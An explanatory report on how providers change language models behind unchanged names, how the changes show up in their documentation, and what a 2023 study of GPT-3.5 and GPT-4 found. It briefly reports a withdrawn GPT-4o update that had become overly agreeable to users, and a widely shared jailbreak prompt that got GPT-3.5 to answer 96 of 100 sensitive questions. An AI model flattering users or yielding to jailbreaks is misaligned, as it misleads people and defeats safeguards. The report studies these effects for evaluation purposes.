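# Silent Model Updates Behind Stable Names and Measured Behavioral Drift

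## What a model name refers to and what can change behind it

Companies that build large language models sell access to them under names such as ChatGPT, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet. A company can keep the same name for months or years while it retrains, replaces or reconfigures the system behind it, sometimes without telling users. Customers, researchers and regulators continue to rely on safety test results that the company published under that name, often on launch day. Those results may no longer apply to the current system, depending on what has changed and by how much.

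### From a product name to the weights that answer

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A company first trains the model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain tone. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the weights. Any further training produces a new checkpoint, even if the weights barely change.

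Customers see model names rather than checkpoints, and these names come in two types. A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a model offered under its own identifier, which often includes a date. An *alias* is a name that points to a snapshot, and the company can later redirect it to a different one. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5* lists the alias "gpt-5" beside the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A name's format does not reliably show its type. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot.

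When a developer's program sends a question to "gpt-5" through the API (the interface by which one program calls another), the provider typically looks up which snapshot of the model's weights the name stands for at that moment and passes the request to a machine that holds a copy. The machine cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to compute a score for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Safety classifiers, which are smaller models that flag forbidden content, may check the question before this process and the answer after it. The reply includes a field with the model's name. The caller cannot see the weights, and as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates*, an audit of what providers disclose after launch, this field is only the provider's assertion.

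In a chat application, the company also puts a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see) ahead of the conversation, connects tools such as web search, and may let a router choose which of several models answers. So one name can refer to different things even at launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router, whereas developers who used the API at launch got direct access to the reasoning model.

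### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after launch into three layers: the model, the system around it and the surface where people use it.

At the model layer, the weights change. The company may train the model further, distill it by training a smaller model to imitate it and serving that one instead, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Quantization makes the model use less memory and cheaper to run, but introduces some rounding error. Abraham and Bucknall give an example from companies that host other developers' models. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves a model of the same name but does not disclose the precision, so a customer of both cannot tell whether they use the same weights.

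The system layer includes the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, tools, routing, the tokenizer and the reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before it answers). A provider can change any of these without changing the weights. For example, Microsoft applies a content filter to GPT-5 models in Azure by default, and OpenAI's own API has no such filter, so a request that passes on one may fail on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes in post-training.

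Changes at the surface layer mean that users get different behavior under the same model name in different places. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated the model called GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats in ChatGPT. People who picked GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, still got the earlier version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by their release months, July and August, because they share a name. The example also shows that the layers overlap, since the surfaces were running different models.

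Choosing a snapshot over an alias protects a developer from only some changes. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. If a developer notices an unexpected difference on a stable identifier, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

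### Silent updates, announced updates and chance

Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behavior and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The definition depends on disclosure, not on the size of the change or the motive for it. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts even if the model's weights stay the same, but replacing the entire model does not count if the provider publishes release notes. When they score providers, they apply a stricter test that requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date, so a post that only advertises a smarter assistant would fail.

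OpenAI announced its August update to GPT-5.6 Sol the same day it made the change. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), it told paying users to expect more reliable facts and more focused answers. Someone who missed the post would have seen the old name next to a new slider for how much thought goes into each response.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated runs of a prompt that tested whether Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would validate ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. The mean score through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no version change between the tests, though on November 7 Musk reposted a message that cited company sources on an update to Grok's system prompts. The paper concludes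 that a silent configuration change affected only the web version. That is a reasonable reading, but the scores can't establish which layer changed, because a new checkpoint served only on the web would have produced the same pattern.

The researchers observed *behavioral drift*, a measured change over time in how a service answers the same inputs under the same name. A silent update is one possible cause of drift, but an announced update can cause it too. A silent update's effects may also go unmeasured because nobody was testing the behavior it altered.

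Chance has to come out of the comparison first, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the model gives token *i* the score z_i, the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the model picks the first about 73% of the time. At T = 0.1 it picks it more than 99.99% of the time. At T = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software simply takes the highest score, a procedure called greedy decoding. Some APIs also accept a seed, a starting value that makes the random draws repeat.

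One might expect temperature 0 to give the same answer every time. Often it doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, with identical prompts at temperature 0, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time and the smaller open model llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. (That paper uses "drift" for this variation from run to run. Here the word keeps the narrower sense of a change over time.)

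Computer arithmetic partly explains why the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of addition matters: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order never changed, the rounding error would be the same every time. But servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order, according to 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the lab's conclusion that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably from the user's side. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026)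 explains. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can change too.

Even a perfectly repeatable server would not guarantee that the same model answers every request. Temperature and seed control how the software picks tokens from the model's scores, but not which weights produce those scores. If the provider points the alias to a new snapshot overnight, repeating yesterday's request at temperature 0 with the same seed may produce a different answer, and produce it just as consistently. Abraham and Bucknall therefore distinguish deterministic control, which reduces variation within one snapshot, from reproducible replay, which would also require the same snapshot to stay deployed.

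For an outside observer, whether one answer at temperature 0 has changed is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was updated. Even an unchanged answer is weak evidence against an update, since two quite different models will both name Paris as the capital of France. In October, a single score of 71 from Grok on the web would have been unremarkable, and the change was visible only across repeated runs.

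### Why companies keep the name

Providers have decent reasons to update a model without changing its name. They can fix a fault for everyone at once, and a patch for a dangerous weakness reaches even people who would never have chosen a new version. They can also lower the cost of serving the model, for example through quantization. Updating in place also spares customers from having to migrate. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company regularly retires older models, and customers may occasionally need to update their software to keep it working. OpenAI gives notice before a retirement but reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

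A developer who has spent weeks adjusting instructions to one version of a model may find that they work less well on the next. OpenAI warns in its API reference that behavior can change between snapshots, and recommends that developers pin a version and run their own tests. The problem is worse for scientists, because a published result about a model is hard to check once the model is gone. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the fast, non-reasoning GPT-5 model, so that its behavior would stay the same after results were published. The user did not mind if OpenAI kept the system prompt secret, as long as it stayed fixed.

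A customer who pins an old snapshot also keeps its faults, including any safety faults the company has since repaired in a newer one. Fixed versions and stable names whose underlying model changes are both useful, and a provider can offer both. This becomes a safety problem when people assume that a claim about a fixed version applies to whatever model the name currently points to.

### What a system card claims

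A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety evaluations. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, dated August 7, 2025, is typical. It covers how often the models produce disallowed content, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), how much they flatter users, and how often they invent facts. It also gives OpenAI's judgment of whether the models are capable enough to need extra safeguards.

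On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, an automated grader passed 99.5% of answers from the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as not unsafe, and 93.4% of answers from the fast model, gpt-5-main. The failure rates were therefore 0.5% and 6.6%, a thirteenfold difference between two models that ChatGPT offered under one name. Each figure applies to a specific version, with specific settings and safeguards, tested on a specific set of prompts at a specific time. Readers tend to shorten this to "GPT-5 is resistant to jailbreaks", which leaves out every condition that can later change.

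OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 compares it with older models that were still in service. OpenAI notes in the card that the older models' values come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. So if this card and the launch card for OpenAI's earlier model o3 give different figures for o3, they may be measurements of two versions.

The cards change too. OpenAI keeps a dated list of revisions to the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. On September 22 it replaced some health-related scores because it had misconfigured the original test. A published score can therefore be wrong even if the model has not changed. OpenAI has also noted on its card for o3 and o4-mini that the system is no longer in production, so readers can tell that the card is a historical record.

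Most cases fall between a live card and a retired one. The name is in use and the card is still up, but something behind the name has changed. Under a workable standard, the card's claims would keep applying only if the change left the measured results roughly the same. Requiring everything to stay the same, including the classifiers and the arithmetic, would void a card at the first routine infrastructure update. Developers don't apply that standard even at launch. OpenAI, for example, did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which the reasoning model does more computation in parallel, because it judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be strong proxies. Requiring only the name to stay the same is far too weak, as the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol show. Finding out whether a change has affected the results takes a new measurement, and whoever makes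 it needs to know which version they are measuring.

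## What providers' own documentation says about changing names

The easiest way to find out which model version a name refers to is to check the provider's documentation. Providers publish changelogs, release notes, model pages and retirement schedules, many of which record when a name moved from one model to another. Providers advertise that some names will move, so customers who build on them have accepted updates in advance, and the only open question is whether the provider explains when it made a change and what the change did. Customers assume other names are fixed, so they have little reason to retest anything that uses them.

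### OpenAI's names for the model in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has a single entry for "chatgpt-4o-latest", dated August 15, 2024, when OpenAI introduced the name in its API as a pointer to the latest GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on September 3 and November 20, 2024, and on January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. Some were substantial. The January update, for example, moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. Only the March entry mentions "chatgpt-4o-latest". For the other updates, developers had to assume that the alias had followed ChatGPT.

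The API alias didn't always get ChatGPT's updates right away. The April 25 update was at first available in ChatGPT but not in the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI withdrew that update four days later because the model had become overly agreeable. It is unclear from OpenAI's release notes whether developers who called the alias ever got that version.

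Even for the well-documented March update to "chatgpt-4o-latest", Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes amounted to one tweet and that the API changelog had no entry newer than March 20. He called the alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI's developer account promised to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks, but the changelog has no entry for one. The last dated general-purpose GPT-4o model it lists is "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". So a researcher who tested the March version through the alias had no documented way to return to it. In one list of its API models, OpenAI gave the "current snapshot" of GPT-4o mini as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", but gave that of "chatgpt-4o-latest" as the alias itself.

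On November 18, 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the alias from the API on February 17, 2026, and it now lists the removal among its past deprecations. It recommended switching to "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", another moving alias, which it shut down on July 23.

These newer aliases included a version number, so a customer knew roughly what family of model to expect, but OpenAI still changed which model within that family they pointed to. It re-pointed "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" on February 10, 2026, and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" thirteen days after releasing it on March 3. Each changelog entry is a single sentence stating that the name now points to the latest model currently used in ChatGPT. To learn what was different, a developer had to find the OpenAI release notes for the same day. In the February notes, OpenAI promised a more measured tone and answers that put the most important information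 first. In the March notes, it promised fewer teasers of the "You'll never believe…" kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the February update as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). That may well be right, but neither the changelog nor the release notes include a measurement that would let a customer check.

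On May 5, 2026 OpenAI introduced "chat-latest", with no version number at all. It initially pointed to GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT at the time, as Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* confirms. A changelog entry on May 28 coincides with a release note about easier reading and fewer bullet-heavy answers. After that the trail gets thinner:

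- **June 24.** OpenAI recorded an update to the "latest Instant model" in ChatGPT, without naming the model or describing its behavior. Its Model Release Notes have no entry between May 28 and July 9.
- **August 6.** OpenAI redefined the alias as the latest model available in ChatGPT to Plus and Pro subscribers. The date matches the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the alias probably moved there.
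- **October 7.** OpenAI added Business and Enterprise customers to the definition. On the same day, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that paying users would get GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and free users the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that "chat-latest" now meant GPT-6 Sol.
- **November 24.** OpenAI reused the October wording and changed only the model family that it recommends for production, from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2.

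None of these four entries describes how the answers changed. The August entry arguably covers the biggest change, because instant models answer without a reasoning step, while OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a reasoning model. A developer who left their code alone may therefore have been moved from one type of model to the other, with a rewritten definition as the only hint.

OpenAI openly says that the model behind the name changes. In every entry, it tells developers to use another model in production and promises regular updates to the underlying snapshot. But it offers no way to stay on one version. Each of its model pages lists the available snapshots, and the only name listed in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* is "chat-latest". This is awkward for safety researchers in particular, because the alias is OpenAI's documented route for testing ChatGPT's current model through the API. Any result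 they get with it applies to an unnamed version, and only until OpenAI replaces that version on an unannounced date.

### Names with and without dates

OpenAI has documented other alias changes much better. On December 15, 2025, it released new dated snapshots of several audio models. On January 13, 2026, it re-pointed the general names, including "gpt-realtime-mini", to those snapshots and told customers which older snapshots to request if they needed the previous behavior. Customers had four weeks to compare the two versions before the switch, and could still go back afterwards. That option ended for "gpt-realtime-mini" on July 23, when OpenAI shut down the model's October 2025 snapshot.

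Under its deprecation policy, OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized variants such as the chat aliases. These notice periods apply only to retirement, so none covers switching a name that stays in service to a different model.

OpenAI's changelog doesn't record every alias move. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when "gpt-4o" had started to point to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The changelog records the release of that snapshot but not the move. Another user posted their own table of about two dozen aliases and their current targets, but it had no dates. Users also recalled that the alias had moved about a month after the snapshot's release, and complained that OpenAI had silently re-pointed audio models. OpenAI confirmed neither claim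 in the thread. One user pointed out that the vast majority of the aliases had only one possible target, so they could not have moved.

OpenAI has largely stopped using dates in the names of its newer models. It will shut down "gpt-5-2025-08-07" on December 11, 2026, and recommends the undated "gpt-5.6-sol" as a replacement. GPT-6 Astra also has an undated name, "gpt-6-astra". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only that name in its snapshot section, with no dated version beneath it. This doesn't show whether the name is a snapshot or an alias, because the page for "chat-latest", an alias that certainly moves, has exactly the same layout and also lists only its own name.

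OpenAI's conduct suggests that the dateless names are fixed in practice. In August it put the new chat model behind "chat-latest" and kept recommending "gpt-5.6-sol" as a separate choice for production. When it released an improved GPT-6 Sol a week after the original, it used the new name "gpt-6.1-sol" instead of re-pointing the old one. This is an inference from past behavior, which OpenAI could confirm by adding a date to the identifier or stating on the model page that the weights will not change.

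### DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In DeepSeek's public release notes, Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that name in nineteen months. At one point, DeepSeek upgraded both "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" to the same model, DeepSeek V2.5, and kept both names for backward compatibility. Customers who had chosen the coding model for its differences from the chat model lost that choice, though their software kept working. DeepSeek published these releases, so they were not silent updates, but a test result for "deepseek-chat" still means very little without a date.

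Google offers auto-updated aliases for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and tells customers that such an alias always points to the latest stable model. Google decides when to update it. In May 2025, Google reportedly redirected a dated name as well, sending requests for the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview labeled 03-25 to the version labeled 05-06. If so, a date in a name did not guarantee a fixed model, at least for previews. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Groq similarly redirects requests for older identifiers of Meta's Llama models to newer variants automatically. Redirection prevents an outage, but it also means customers don't get an error message when their model is gone.

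Anthropic offers both aliases and fixed identifiers. Its aliases point to a recommended version and "update over time". Before the Claude 4.6 generation, customers could recognize a fixed identifier by its date. Since then, Anthropic has issued fixed identifiers without dates, so the snapshot "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks just like an older alias. This resemblance misleads even specialists such as Abraham and Bucknall, who call "claude-sonnet-4-6" an alias in one passage of their audit but correctly describe the 4.6 identifiers as immutable in another. Anthropic has committed in writing to keeping these identifiers fixed, which OpenAI has not done for "gpt-6-astra".

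| Name | Type | What it pointed to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Moving alias | GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT | August 15, 2024 to February 17, 2026 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | Moving alias | GPT-5.2 Instant; new version from February 10, 2026 | December 11, 2025 to August 10, 2026 |
| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | Moving alias | GPT-5.3 Instant; new version from March 16, 2026 | March 3 to August 10, 2026 |
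| chat-latest | Moving alias | GPT-5.5 Instant | May 5, 2026; updated May 28 |
| | | Unnamed Instant model | June 24, 2026 |
| | | Probably GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 6, 2026 |
| | | Probably GPT-6 Sol | October 7, 2026 |
| | | Unnamed model | November 24, 2026 |
| gpt-realtime-mini | Alias with dated snapshots | 2025-10-06 snapshot, then 2025-12-15 snapshot | Moved January 13, 2026 |
| gpt-6-astra | Dateless; no written commitment on its model page | Only itself | From September 3, 2026 |
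| deepseek-chat | Moving alias | Ten successive releases | Nineteen months from May 2024 |
| Auto-updated Gemini aliases | Moving alias | Latest stable Gemini model | Moves with each stable release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview 03-25 | Dated preview | Reportedly the 05-06 version | From May 2025 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Moving alias | Version that Anthropic recommends | Updates over time |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Dateless fixed identifier | One snapshot | From its release |

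### Changed behavior under an unchanged name

On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images (converted them into numbers the model can process). The bug had degraded the models' understanding of images, and OpenAI expected the fix to improve results on visual tasks, including computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen. The names "gpt-6-sol" and "gpt-6-luna" did not change. OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

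That was good advice, and it applies to safety evaluations too. A model that misreads a screen may fail at a harmful task it could complete after the repair, so a reassuring result from those three days may no longer hold. OpenAI did not say in the entry whether it had rerun its own safety tests. It had made a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after that model's release, and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

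Neither entry settles whether the weights changed. By contrast, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026, it added that the model and its weights were unchanged. Even a statement like that covers only the model, not the rest of the system.

### What the documents leave out

A changelog entry is good evidence that the model behind a name changed, and usually of the date, because the provider knows when it made the change and has little reason to invent one. It is poor evidence of how behavior changed, since phrases such as "more measured" and "better paced" come without test results and describe what the company intended or liked. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2024, it wrote in its release notes that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still an area of research.

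The lack of a changelog entry is even weaker evidence that a model has not changed. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses, but the release notes contain no entry for the deployment. If the monitoring had found nothing, the notes might never have mentioned the snapshot.

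The other case concerns the reasoning budget. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and, by mistake, for a third, called Extended, which users choose when they want the most careful answers. It restored the Extended setting on February 4 and explained the changes in a note that day. For 25 days, users who chose the same model and setting as before got less computation, and the release notes didn't mention it. OpenAI added that it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments, so more such changes are likely. Both cases came to light because OpenAI found a fault and chose to explain it, so they don't show how many harmless or unnoticed changes went unlisted.

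Providers also change their documents. In a retirement notice dated May 8, 2026, OpenAI recommends "gpt-5.6-sol" as the replacement for two chat aliases, but it did not release that model until July 9. It must have revised the table after sending the notice, probably to keep the advice useful, but there is no sign of the revision on the page. Abraham and Bucknall addressed this problem by consulting Internet Archive copies from up to a year before their scoring date. Anyone who cites a provider's page as evidence of what a name meant should also consult archived copies, or save a copy on the day of the test.

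## Comparing two versions: the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A changelog can show that a name moved to a new model, but someone has to test both versions to find out how the answers changed. The best-known comparison of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that then powered ChatGPT. They found large differences after three months, some for the better and some for the worse. The study became famous for reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, a figure they later replaced. The models are obsolete, but the study and its correction still show what a comparison of two versions can establish and how easily one can go wrong.

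### How the comparison worked

OpenAI's API offered a March snapshot and a June snapshot of each model. Chen and colleagues sent every question as a user prompt, left the system prompt at its default, and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

The study used eight tasks, with one main measure for each. For two kinds of math problem and a medical licensing exam, it measured accuracy, the share of correct answers. For sensitive questions and an opinion survey, it measured the response rate, the share of questions the model answered directly. For programming problems, it counted a program as "directly executable" if the automatic judge on LeetCode, a coding practice site, accepted the model's output without edits. For visual puzzles and multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several sources, it checked for an exact match with the reference answer.

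They also recorded two measures on every task. Verbosity is the length of the output in characters. The *mismatch rate* is the share of prompts on which the two versions give different final answers:

mismatch rate = (prompts with different final answers) / (all prompts)

Two answers that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning count as a match. The mismatch rate therefore excludes changes in style, but it includes changes that may not show in the average score.

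The table gives the main results from the revised paper. One math task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers), accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
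| Counting happy numbers (500 questions), accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100), response rate | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same questions inside a jailbreak prompt, response rate | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions), response rate | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Multi-hop questions, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Code (50 problems), directly executable | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
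| Code after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Medical exam, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% | 54–55% | 54–55% |
| Visual puzzles (467), exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Some of the largest measured changes came from formatting. The prompt for the programming problems asked for only code, and the March version of GPT-4 returned only code. The June version added marks that a chat window uses to display code, and the judge rejected them as invalid Python. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version. The change would have broken a program that used the output directly, even though someone reading the answers in a chat window would have received better code.

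On the multi-hop questions, formatting instead lowered the score of the March version of GPT-4. The models ran inside LangChain, a popular software framework that required answers in a fixed format. When asked whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans, the March version correctly found that both were Democrats, but it didn't use the format, so LangChain returned an error. Its score of 1.2% is therefore a poor measure of how well it could answer questions.

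### Prime numbers and a test with one right answer

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, posted in July 2023, covered only four tasks. The prime-number test had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", and all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). Some press coverage misreported the test. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, told Fortune's readers that the researchers had asked about the number 17077 repeatedly.

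If every number on a test is prime, the score only measures how often the model answers "prime". On a mixed test, the accuracy is

A = q × a_p + (1 − q) × a_c

where q is the share of primes, a_p the accuracy on primes and a_c the accuracy on composites (numbers with smaller factors). A program that always answers "composite" has a_p = 0 and a_c = 1, so it scores 1 − q. That is 0% on a test made up of primes, 50% on a test that is half primes, and 100% on a test made up of composites. The program knows equally little in each case.

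June GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a program that always answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the June version got 499 of them right. It got only 12 of the 500 primes right, or 2.4%. That makes 511 correct answers out of 1,000, which matches the published score of 51.1%, so both percentages reflect the same behavior. The average June answer was 3.9 characters long, about the length of "[No]".

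GPT-4 still got worse at the task as posed, from 84.0% to 51.1%, likely because it stopped working through the problem. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In March, adding this instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it barely changed accuracy (51.0% without it and 51.1% with it) because the model skipped the steps and gave only an answer. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to the correct "Yes", so its official answer was wrong, while the June version reasoned before answering.

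The happy-number task shows a similar collapse. The June version of GPT-4 answered "one" to most questions, and its average response shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so always answering "one" would have scored about 33%, close to the June version's 35.2%.

### Refusals and a known jailbreak

The task most relevant to safety used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. Chen and colleagues labeled all the responses by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21 questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. The mismatch rates, 16% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3.5, equal the differences between the March and June response rates, so each model changed in only one direction. GPT-4 stopped answering 16 questions and started answering none that it had previously refused, while GPT-3.5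 started answering 6 and stopped answering none. Six questions is a small sample, though it would be fairly unusual for six random changes to all go in the same direction.

The researchers also put each question inside a widely shared jailbreak prompt. GPT-4's response rate under this attack fell from 78% to 31%, a clear improvement, but GPT-3.5's only fell from 100% to 96%. In June, GPT-3.5 refused 92 of the 100 questions when they were asked plainly but answered 96 when they came with the jailbreak. A refusal rate on plain questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists an attack.

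Someone who relied in July on tests of the March versions would have overestimated how often GPT-4 answered such questions and underestimated how often GPT-3.5 did. The two models changed in opposite directions even though the same company released both updates on the same day, so even the direction of a change in one model is a poor guide to another. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had deployed a stronger safety layer with the June version of GPT-4, but they could not confirm this from the responses alone.

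The updates also made refusals less informative. When asked to explain why women are inferior, the March versions declined and explained why the premise was discriminatory, while the June versions only apologized briefly. GPT-4's average response to the sensitive questions shrank from about 650 characters to 140. A safety score that counts only refusals would not detect this change, though whether it is a loss depends on what one wants from a refusal.

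The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. When asked whether the United States would be more or less important in the world in 30 years, the March version picked "less important", while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. Researchers who studied GPT-4's political leanings in the spring would have been largely unable to repeat the study with the same questions in the summer.

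### Changes that the average score hides

On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy slipped from 86.6% to 82.4%, a loss of 4.2 points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. Let r be the share of questions on which a right answer became wrong, w the share on which a wrong answer became right, and o the share on which one wrong answer replaced another. Then

r − w = 4.2 and r + w + o = 12.2

Adding the two equations gives 2r + o = 16.4, where r is the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong and o is the percentage that went from one wrong answer to another. Since o can't be negative, r is at most 8.2%. If r is that high, the June version also corrected 4.0% of the answers. At the other extreme, it corrected nothing, made 4.2% of the answers wrong, and swapped one wrong answer for another on 8.0%. (A figure caption in the paper puts the loss in accuracy at 4.5 points, which would raise the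 maximum for r to just under 8.4%.) Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version fixed old errors and made new ones, which is probably true but can't be proved from the two published numbers.

The same can happen in safety tests. A model could refuse 95% of dangerous requests both before and after an update, but fail to refuse a different set afterward. A system card that reports only the overall rate would still look up to date, but a customer who had blocked the earlier failures would be exposed to new ones they didn't know about.

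Some mismatch between versions is due to chance, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often two runs of the same version disagreed on the opinion survey. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 27% of the questions, even though it answered nearly all of them both times. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Subtracting even the higher figure leaves about 20 percentage points of change attributable to the update.

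The study gives no such baseline for the medical exam. If GPT-4 was about as unstable there as GPT-3.5 was on the survey, a good part of the 12.2% could be chance, and the update's effect would be smaller than the calculation suggests. For the visual puzzles, both versions produced identical output on more than 90% of the puzzles according to the text, but more than 60% of the outputs changed according to a figure caption, so the mismatch rate for that task is unreliable.

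### Did GPT-4 become less capable?

Within days of the study's first version, many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do if suitably prompted, from its *behavior*, what it does in response to a given prompt. In their account, a model gains its capabilities during pre-training, a long and expensive first phase that a company doesn't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning afterwards is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Updates should therefore change behavior a lot and capability very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the study that contradicted this.

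The code results support the paper's critics, who complained that its first version penalized GPT-4 for extra text without checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version of GPT-4 outscored the earlier one.

Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test with 500 composite numbers. March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite", so they concluded that both were guessing and that all four models were "equally awful". This is hard to reconcile with the revised paper, where March GPT-4 scored 84.0% on a balanced set of primes and composites. If the revision kept the first version's 97.6% score on primes for March GPT-4, as it evidently kept the June score, March GPT-4 must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly.

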